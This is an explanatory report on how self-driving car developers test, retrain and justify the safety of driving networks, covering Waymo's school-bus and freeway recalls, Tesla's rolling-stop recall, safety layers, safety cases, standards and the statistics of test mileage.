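Suppose a self-driving car waits behind a vehicle when its network gives that vehicle a high enough score. The network adds 0.3 for a large vehicle and 0.1 for flashing lights. A stalled truck scores 0.3, so the car goes round it, which is fine. A school bus with its lights flashing scores 0.4, so the car passes it too, which is illegal and dangerous. The engineers retrain the network on school buses until they score 0.8. Every training example contains both a large vehicle and flashing lights, so training raises both numbers equally, to 0.5 and 0.3.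 The car now waits for school buses, but it also waits behind stalled trucks, which score 0.5.

The same thing happens in a network with billions of numbers. Let *g* list how the error on the new example changes with each trained number, and let *h* list how the network's output in some other scene changes with each of them. A small training step of size η changes that other output by about

−η(*g* · *h*)

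The dot product is zero only if the two scenes depend on different numbers or the effects happen to cancel. It will be tiny for most pairs of scenes, but there are many scenes, and a tiny change matters when the car was already close to deciding the other way.

Engineers usually protect what the car has already learned by mixing old examples in with the new ones, though this protects only the kinds of scenes they include. If they also train on stalled trucks, with a target of 0.3, the number for the trucks settles at 0.3 and the other at 0.5, and the car handles both vehicles correctly.

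Engineers run regression tests, in which the old and new versions drive the same stored scenes in simulation. The total number of failures can be misleading. Suppose the old version fails 100 scenes out of 100,000 and the new one fails 60. Of those 60, 40 might be scenes that the old version passed. Someone has to look at those 40, because they might share a serious problem, such as errors around school buses.

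The simulated traffic also has to react to the car. If a new version brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, a replayed vehicle behind will drive into it, and the test will show a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Waymo calls plain replay insufficient for this reason. Its automated critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles and the millions its cars drive on the road each week.

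### The school bus recall

In 2025, a regression in Waymo's software reached the road despite such tests. On 20 August, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this method interacted with an older feature that keeps the company's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. The software would then calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

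The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better overall. Testing each part separately, which is one of Aurora's main arguments for a modular design, could easily have missed the problem, as could a short simulation that ended a few seconds after the car had correctly stopped. The filing doesn't explain why Waymo's tests missed it.

| Date | What happened |
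|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo filed recall 25E-084 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Austin's school district reported two more incidents |
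| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, while NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the federal investigation. Nobody was hit in any of these incidents. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the 19 violations Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

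After the fix, Waymo's software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. NuTonomy's engineers could have made the same change by swapping two lines in a rulebook. Waymo hasn't said whether it used a rule, retraining or both, and it describes the rest of the update only as "other enhancements" around school buses.

The fault may not have been the only cause. Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing extended stop arms, which suggests that cars sometimes did this before the August release. The schools counted more incidents than the 12 traffic citations Waymo linked to the fault, though some incidents may not have led to a citation.

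The Washington Times (2025) noted in December that school officials in Austin had reported at least three more passings after the update. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, so changing the software's priorities probably could not have prevented that incident. The NTSB says the bus in the incident two days later was on a special-needs route. It has not published a cause for either incident.

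Waymo could have withdrawn its cars while it investigated. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether it had done so. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall and promised further fixes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars were still driving in Austin at pick-up time on 12 January. But buses pick pupils up all over the city, so keeping the cars away from schools might not have prevented the January incidents.

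NHTSA's review covers 2,895 cars. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. The fix may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completion of the fix, and roughly 30 school weeks followed before the review opened. If the later incidents were spread evenly over those 30 weeks, the fix could have cut the weekly rate by two-thirds and most incidents would still have happened after it.

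Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This makes the early results of the fix look worse, because if the incidents also stopped in March, most of them happened in the roughly 13 school weeks between the fix and then, at a weekly rate less than 40% below the rate before the fix. The fleet may have driven more miles by then, so the improvement per mile could have been larger.

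The total count is redacted from the public version of NHTSA's file, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many school buses its cars meet. As of early December 2026, the review still appeared to be open, with no official finding on whether the fix was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes. A change made after the January incidents may have solved the problem, but outsiders can't tell unless Waymo publishes what it changed and how many buses its cars stopped for.

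### Leaving the freeway

Waymo instead restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones on six occasions. The company kept the restrictions until it had improved how its cars were alerted to closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes, and Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

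The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard. As with the school buses, part of the fault was that the cars had put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. Waymo's update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and slowed the cars down when they might be in one. All affected cars had the update by 29 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them back on Bay Area freeways around the start of August.

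The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

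California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city, including those outside California, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then recalled 4,488 cars, although it had no permanent fix.

A big advantage of taking driverless cars off the freeway is that it works even if the engineers have misunderstood the cause. Neither the April measures nor the June update covered the ways cars later got into closed lanes, but a driverless car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. However, passengers get slower rides on city streets, which generally have more crashes per mile than freeways. Waymo also loses driverless experience on the roads where its software most needs to improve, although it still tests there with specialists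 at the wheel.

Waymo withdrew from the freeways but relied on a software fix for the school buses, perhaps because freeways are easier to avoid. Waymo can exclude them on a map, and many trips don't need them. School buses can stop on almost any street, so avoiding them would mean suspending much of the service twice a day.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, for a fault it had already fixed. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo's cars had also stopped correctly for many of the school buses, so a test that only checks whether a car stops would miss both faults.

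### A rolling stop by design

In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and used a software update to turn off a feature that broke traffic law by design. The feature, included in test versions of Full Self-Driving from October 2020, let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

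The engineers had decided that a slow roll was an acceptable risk under those conditions, and many human drivers would agree. But the law required a full stop, and a slow roll would have endangered any pedestrian the cameras missed. Because the engineers had written the feature as a set of conditions, regulators could object to it specifically, and Tesla could remove it without retraining anything or wondering what else would change.

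The end-to-end network that Tesla introduced two years later could also learn from human drivers to roll through stop signs, and this time engineers had no feature to turn off. They would need recordings of full stops to train the habit away. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people make full stops, so 200,000 recorded stops would yield about 1,000 useful examples. A rule that the car must reach zero speed at a stop sign would be much simpler, if the company were willing to add it.

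### Learning from interventions

The most useful training examples are often those that follow a mistake. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, who later joined Aurora, published a method for collecting them called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a first policy on recordings of an expert.
2. The policy drives, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
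3. The expert labels each situation with the right action.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy.
5. They repeat the process with the new policy.

DAgger addresses how small errors compound in imitation learning. If a copying network makes mistakes in a fraction ε of familiar situations, its total mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*². Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger can reduce this to roughly ε*T*, as long as single mistakes are easy to recover from. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, this would reduce about 10 mistakes in the worst case to about 0.1.

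Developers can't let a bad policy keep driving on a public road just to collect examples, but they can use takeovers instead. When the car goes wrong, the driver takes the wheel, and the recording of what the driver does next becomes the label. This means the driver decides which situations get a label, and drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 examples of a car passing a pedestrian standing at the kerb without braking. Nervous drivers add 90 takeovers in which they brake at 3 m/s² for pedestrians who did not intend to cross. A network trained on squared error learns the average braking rate, 0.03 m/s², which is too little for anyone to notice. But real corrections are rare and valuable, so engineers may count each takeover 50 times. The 90 needless takeovers then make up 31% of the total weight, and the network learns to brake at about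 0.9 m/s² for everyone standing at a kerb.

Engineers can remove many of these examples by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover and keeping only those in which it would have crashed, broken a law or come too close to something. The simulation needs a good model of how other people would have reacted. Drivers who press the accelerator to cancel needless braking also provide examples that teach the network to brake less readily.

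A missing intervention can mislead the network too. If a car rolls past a stop sign while its driver is looking at a phone, the recording looks like one of a drive that the driver approved. When a driver brakes late for a red light, the car's mistake is in the seconds before the takeover, so engineers must take care not to train on those seconds as good driving. Remote workers' wrong answers can also mislead a network. If it were trained on the wrong "No" from 12 January, it would learn that a bus with its stop arms out has no active signals.

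Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so the company uses a model called the Waymo Critic to find driving mistakes. It trains large versions of the model to judge driving, then uses smaller versions to search the fleet's records. The Critic flags awkward turns and uncomfortable braking as well as illegal and dangerous driving, so in principle it can also catch overly cautious driving.

Retraining the network on corrected versions of what the Critic flags resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. The Critic's accuracy matters more now that Waymo has far more recordings of its own driverless cars than of human drivers. If the Critic misses bad driving behaviour, the network may keep learning from recordings of it.

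The Critic can also miss the same things as the car it evaluates, because Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its Critic from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each job. If that model doesn't recognise a stop arm at an unusual angle, the car may drive past the school bus, the Critic may not flag the error, and the simulator may not reproduce the scene correctly when engineers test a fix. This makes independent evidence particularly valuable. In Austin, some of it came from the school buses, whose cameras photograph any vehicle that passes while the stop arms are out.

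## How does a safety case treat an override?

Before a company releases a software fix or takes the driver out of the car, someone has to decide that the car is safe enough. Many developers justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases widely, as Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes. If a company relies on a safety layer to catch its network's mistakes, its safety case has to show that the layer catches them.

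### Claims, evidence and objections

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned parts. In these templates, a case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support or refute each of them. They also have to show that the narrow claims together are enough to establish the broad one.

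The claim that the safety layer stops unsafe plans is too vague to test. A more precise version might be that on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the layer rejects at least 95% of the plans that would cause a collision, early enough for the fallback to prevent the collision. An engineer could divide that into five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer has the right positions for other road users | Its detections match hand-labelled recordings | A stalled truck hides a motorcycle from every sensor | Assume a hidden motorcycle and limit the car's speed |
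| It recognises dangerous plans | It rejects bad plans that engineers insert into recorded drives | The inserted mistakes are cruder than the network's own | Test it on mistakes the network really made |
| It acts in time | Engineers time it on the car's computer | The computer had little else to do | Repeat the test under the heaviest load |
| The fallback prevents the crash | Hard stops work on a test track | The track had no traffic behind the car | Add following and oncoming vehicles |
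| The layer is running whenever the car drives | It keeps working when engineers disable other parts | One operating-system fault could stop both the layer and the network | Run the layer on a separate computer |

Bloomfield and colleagues call such objections defeaters. The hidden motorcycle is a reason to think that a claim is false, while the crude test mistakes are a reason to doubt the evidence for a claim that may still be true. A good safety case records both kinds and how the engineers dealt with them.

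An answer often needs its own evidence, such as grounds for the speed the engineers assume for the hidden motorcycle. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a separate standard, IEEE 2846-2022, covers such assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave.

To answer some objections, the company has to narrow its safety claim. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that safety layers based on distances and speeds are not designed to detect when a network has misread a direction or detected something that isn't there. If the network steers the car the wrong way into an empty one-way street, a distance check will not detect the error. The engineers can limit the claim to collisions with objects the layer detects, but they then need some other protection against wrong turns.

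The claim is also incomplete, because a layer that rejected every plan would satisfy it. The safety case therefore needs a second claim, that the layer's false overrides don't create an unreasonable risk. The evidence for that would include data on rear-end crashes after sudden braking and on how long cars spend blocking roads.

### Measuring what the layer misses

To support a figure like 95%, engineers have to work out which of the layer's decisions were right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this from driving logs. If the layer allowed a plan, engineers can usually tell whether it was right from what happened next. If it intervened, the outcome doesn't show whether it was right, because a car that brakes and doesn't crash may have avoided a collision or stopped for nothing.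 Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the override, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, with two false overrides and two missed dangers. If 40 of the plans were dangerous, the layer missed 5% of them. But a company that recorded only "four errors" could not tell whether the layer had missed none of the dangerous plans or 10% of them. The layer's overall accuracy would be 99.992% in either case. Salako and Muhammad found that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

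Even the detailed log is weak evidence. A layer with a true miss rate of 17% could plausibly miss only two dangerous plans out of 40. If the layer makes ten decisions a second, 50,000 decisions cover only 83 minutes of driving, and each decision is usually almost identical to the one before.

Simulation lets engineers test the override layer on a larger number of dangerous driving plans, but they need to count needless interventions as well as prevented crashes. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends testing the layer inside the whole driving system, because simulated driving has revealed safety violations that tests of separate parts on stored data missed.

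Engineers can also search for the layer's weak spots. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) used an algorithm that alters simulated traffic scenes until a learned monitor makes wrong predictions, then retrained the monitor on those scenes. Such a search is useful for finding problems before they appear in real driving, but it gives a poor estimate of the miss rate because the algorithm picks scenes for their difficulty rather than how often they occur. Their monitor also takes its information from the driving system's own modules, so it may be wrong when they are.

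### Mistakes that also blind the layer

If a safety layer's misses are unrelated to the network's errors, a layer with a 5% miss rate cuts dangerous errors from ten per million hours to 0.5, a 20-fold improvement. A weakness shared by the layer and the network can wipe out most of that benefit.

Now let 10% of the network's errors have a cause that blinds the layer too, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from the cameras both rely on. All of those errors get through, along with 5% of the rest:

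10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 1.45 per million hours

The improvement is now only about 7-fold. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) uses a similar quantity for industrial safety equipment, the probability that a failure in one channel disables the others at the same time.

| Errors that blind the layer | Other errors the layer misses | Errors getting through per million hours | Improvement |
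|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.50 | 20-fold |
| 10% | 5% | 1.45 | 6.9-fold |
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.23 | 8.2-fold |
| 10% | None | 1.00 | 10-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 0.98 | 10.3-fold |

Halving the shared errors helps slightly more than eliminating all the layer's other errors. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore probably add a different kind of sensor to the layer before refining its rules.

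A company could sincerely believe the 20-fold figure. Its engineers might test the layer by inserting bad trajectories into recorded drives. This leaves the layer's perception of the scene intact, so the tests contain no errors shared by the network and the layer, and they give a miss rate of 5%. A representative sample of the network's real errors would give 14.5%.

Collecting that sample takes a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of errors are shared with the layer, the engineers need about 30 real errors, none of them shared. At one error every 100,000 hours, that means 3 million hours of driving. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph would need about 19 weeks. To lower the limit to 1%, it would need 300 such errors and more than three and a half years, with the same software throughout.

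A safety case can instead argue from the design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines safety layers that use some of the network's own outputs. Engineers can no longer assume that such a layer is free of faults, but the paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if those outputs come from functions independent of the one the layer is checking. For example, a layer that looks for missed obstacles might use the network's lane markings but not its list of objects. Independence is harder to justify for an end-to-end network, where the same learned parameters may help to find both lanes and obstacles.

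### What the standards require

No single standard covers every way a learned policy and its safety layer can fail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes four of the five main documents, and the American standards body UL publishes the other.

| Document | Current edition | Main concern | For the learned policy | For the safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions | Reliable hardware and software to run it | Written safety requirements, and tests of the code and of the whole layer |
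| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough | A search for conditions in which it drives dangerously | A search for missed dangers and harmful false overrides |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Errors by AI | Safety requirements, suitable training data and tests | The same if the layer is learned, plus monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | The whole automated vehicle, at Levels 3 and 4 | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and tests against it | A defined part in the design, and a review when the software changes |
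| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The completeness of the safety case | An argument that covers machine learning | Evidence that the fallback works |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well those people could control it. The rating determines how rigorously the engineers must develop and check the parts involved. This approach suits a simple rule-based layer, which *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) would present as a verifiable safety mechanism. But the standard does not address how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned, according to the scope of a new draft of Part 8 (ISO, 2026). It is little help if a working computer runs a network as designed and the network drives the car into a motorcycle. National standards bodies have been voting on the draft since 14 October.

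ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers that crash. Under this approach, Aurora sorts driving situations by whether its truck can handle them and whether its engineers know about them. The engineers know that the truck can't handle icy roads, so Aurora keeps it off them. Dangerous situations nobody has thought of are much harder to address, and Aurora gives the example of a developer who had never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades. False overrides also belong under this standard, since a layer that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be working as designed.

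ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors and inadequate outputs from AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a life cycle in which developers begin with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI, then manage the data and train the model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that AI models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while parts without AI stay under ISO 26262. An RSS distance check would therefore come under ISO 26262. Waymo's AI-based validation layer would need the same sort of evidence about training and data as the network it checks.

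*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI parts. It says no one has done this for Level 3 systems. The independence problem makes that division especially difficult. If the car may have only 0.5 dangerous errors per million hours and the engineers assume the layer reduces them 20-fold, they will allow the network ten per million hours. If the layer actually reduces them 7-fold, the car will have nearly three times as many dangerous errors as intended.

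ISO/TS 5083 brings these pieces together for the whole vehicle, with sections on the safety case, choosing a limit for acceptable risk, monitoring vehicles in the field and managing changes after release (ISO (2025)). Its material on AI is in an informative annex, so a company can follow the document without adopting that material. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that developers of Level 3 to 5 systems need both UL 4600 and ISO 5083, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough. Practice is still changing quickly, and ISO has already marked two of its newest documents for revision, ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025 (ISO (2025)) and ISO/PAS 8800 two months later (ISO (2024)).

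According to UL, UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must address and leaves the design to the developer. The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). An independent assessor must review the case but may be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. When the assessor signs off, Philip Koopman told the magazine, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The company gets no certificate and doesn't have to announce that it passed.

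### What companies publish

Waymo has published much more about its method than about its results. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe how the company constructs its safety case, and call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". The safety case's main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's engineers then look for hazards in the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, including remote assistance.

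In 2025, Waymo added the criteria it uses to approve a release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve, several of which bear on overrides:

- *Collision avoidance testing* compares the car with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, when someone else causes a dangerous situation.
- *Predicted collision risk* compares expected crashes per million miles with human rates, by severity.
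- *Rules of the road compliance* measures how often the car breaks particular traffic laws.
- *Impeded progress* covers improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, which are typical results of false overrides.
- *Field safety* covers problems that appear after release, and can lead Waymo to suspend some or all of the service.

None of the twelve criteria measures the safety layer separately. A release could pass because the network is excellent, because the layer catches many of its mistakes, or for both reasons. Passengers may not care which, but the difference matters when Waymo retrains the network, because a car that relies heavily on the layer is more at risk from mistakes the layer can't detect.

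The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board can approve a release with limits, for instance on how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, though all of these reviewers work for Waymo. The check is sensible because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

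The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can see that Waymo measures improper stops but not how many it accepts. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on measures before setting targets, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

Aurora has been more open about its argument. It published the first version of its Safety Case Framework in August 2021 (Aurora, 2021), with claims under five headings: the truck drives well, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands attacks and misuse, and comes from a trustworthy company. Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. When an operator is aboard, the case includes claims about the operator's training and ability to control the truck. Aurora must replace those claims if the truck runs without an operator.

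When the truck passes the test for a requirement, Aurora updates the evidence and closes the claim. If the truck fails, the company may fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have its Safety Review Board accept the risk. A completed safety case can therefore contain known risks that senior managers have accepted. Accepting some risk is unavoidable, but the report doesn't list the risks the board has accepted.

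Aurora says its backup systems have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason, but it gives no figure. The backups it lists are for equipment such as brakes, steering, power and computing. Like Tesla's paired processors, they offer little protection against software that overlooks a pedestrian.

Aurora also paid for an outside review. In 2026, the safety company Edge Case spent three months examining the whole structure of Aurora's safety case and checking a sample of claims against the evidence. It concluded that the case was well structured and that facts supported the claims. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence over its reports. The review is better evidence than a company's own assurance, but the announcement doesn't list which claims Edge Case sampled or what problems it found.

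Tesla and Wayve don't appear to have published comparable claims or release criteria. A safety case for Tesla's supervised system would need strong evidence that drivers notice the network's mistakes in time. Wayve supplies software to carmakers, so a carmaker such as Nissan would have to combine Wayve's evidence with its own about the car.

Outsiders can examine the structure of Aurora's argument, ask why Waymo chose its twelve criteria, and compare both with crash reports and recalls. But they can't work out how often either company's safety layer intervenes, how many dangers it misses, or how many of those the network also misses. UL 4600 doesn't require a company to show its safety case to outsiders, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Some laws require companies to give a safety case to regulators.

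### How many miles would be enough?

A company might hope to skip most of this argument by driving a very long way without hurting anyone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far that would be. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is

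e^(−λ*n*)

If a fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of having caused no deaths falls to 5% after about 3/λ miles, where λ is the human rate of deaths per mile. That is about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving.

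In 2016 this seemed to prove that test driving could never be enough. Waymo has since come closer than most people would have expected. Its cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver when it compared its crashes with those of human drivers in December 2023 (Waymo (2024)), and they have now driven more than 200 million. At 4 million miles a week, they can drive 275 million in about 16 months.

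Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Over 200 million miles, average human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths and have an 11% chance of causing none. Injuries are common enough to provide stronger evidence. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 154 over the same distance. If a robotaxi fleet caused half as many, luck alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference.

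A safety case can use the car's record on public roads as evidence, but a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar streets, in similar weather, and the same definition of an injury. A good record in one place is also weak evidence about another. For example, Waymo's cars had a long record on city streets before they started driving into closed freeway lanes.

Crash rates also measure the whole car, so a good record doesn't show how much the safety layer contributed to it.

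Strictly speaking, a retrained network is a new driver, so the miles driven by the previous version don't count toward its safety record. If a company replaces its software every six weeks and drives 4 million miles a week, each version covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would cause an average of about 18 injuries and 0.25 deaths over that distance, so the company could notice a big rise in injuries but would learn almost nothing about deaths.

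Starting from zero after every update would be excessive, since most updates change the driving little. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that let earlier miles count towards a new version if there is good reason to think it is no worse than the old one. Favarò and colleagues similarly describe using data from earlier releases that are still relevant to how the car behaves. But the company then has to show that the new version is no worse, and the overall crash rate can miss a new fault. Waymo's August 2025 release made cars drive past school buses, which would hardly have affected that rate.

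After the network is updated, only part of the evidence for an override still applies. The proof of a distance formula holds, but the 5% miss rate may not, because it depends on which mistakes the network makes. A retrained network might make fewer of the mistakes that the override layer can catch and just as many of those it can't. The car would be safer, but the layer would miss a larger share of the network's mistakes.

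Companies can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by releasing new software gradually. Waymo gives an update to part of its fleet first and watches whether the cars behave as predicted. This works well for common faults, but a fault that appears only around school buses may take many cars and several school days to detect.

### Can a good average excuse a repeated violation?

Waymo's school-bus incidents raise a problem that more mileage can't solve. A hypothetical fleet that causes a fifth as many injuries as human drivers would injure about 31 people over 200 million miles, instead of 154. If its cars illegally passed 30 school buses over the same distance, each time with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, the expected harm would be 0.03 injured children, which is tiny on average compared with the 123 injuries avoided.

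Critics object that nobody would accept this defence from a taxi driver who illegally passed school buses but had an otherwise clean record. The fleet's violations also come from a fault that its engineers know about and every car may share, so each repetition is partly the company's choice. The good average mostly benefits passengers and other road users, while the children at the bus stop bear the extra risk. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a guess, and until a car hits a child, the violations are the best evidence that it may be wrong.

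The industry's definition of safety supports the critics here. Under ISO 26262, as quoted by Favarò and colleagues (2023), a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Society treats passing a stopped school bus as worse than its average contribution to injuries would suggest, so a company can't meet that definition with average injury figures alone.

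The reply is that a rule against any repeated violation would also hurt people. Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, as several did in Austin on 12 January. If a regulator took the imaginary fleet off the road for the eight weeks Waymo needed to find and fix its fault, and human drivers covered those 32 million miles instead, they would injure about 25 people where the fleet would have injured about 5, which is a lot of extra harm to accept to prevent a few illegal passes.

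A good average safety record is a reason not to ground a whole fleet automatically, but it doesn't excuse the violation. A company can usually keep the good average and fix the fault separately, by adding a rule, keeping cars away from certain streets at certain times or having a second remote worker confirm that a bus is not loading. If such a measure adds only a few minutes of delay, the 123 avoided injuries are irrelevant, because the fleet would avoid them anyway. The average matters only when the company can't stop the violations without giving up much of the safety benefit.

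Waymo accepts much of the criticism in principle. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between average results and behaviour in single events a "false choice" and want companies to measure both. Compliance with traffic rules is one of their twelve criteria, and they report that single events have blocked releases and restricted service in the past. But no criterion automatically outranks the others, and the targets are secret. Waymo kept driving in Austin at school pick-up time after the violations became public, and outsiders can't tell whether its targets allowed for that or its managers made an exception.

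Like the filters in the maze experiment, a safety layer can do well on average and still miss many dangers of one kind, such as plans that endanger children near school buses. A company could address this by making a separate claim about each such danger, for example that the car stays stopped for a school bus with its signals on in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would require the car to stop correctly for about 3,000 buses in a row, and safe miles elsewhere could not make up for a failure.

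## What do the law and regulators require?

No major jurisdiction appears to require a separate safety layer that checks a network's plans. Several require a safety case or soon will, and regulations for fully driverless cars mostly don't require a person who can take over. Companies can still choose between an end-to-end network and one constrained by rules.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Safety case? | Who judges whether the car is safe enough? |
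|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Agreed in June 2026, could take effect in January 2027 | Yes | A national approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Similar documents | A national approval authority |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly in force | Through the UN regulation | An approval authority, then the transport secretary |
| US federal safety law | In force | No | The maker, unless NHTSA finds a defect |
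| US SELF DRIVE Act | A bill in committee | Yes | The maker |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published in July 2026, takes effect in July 2027 | Yes | The authorities that approve the model |

### Approval before sale

In Europe and much of Asia, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a model. The United Nations forum that writes shared vehicle rules adopted its first rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one version becomes binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law.

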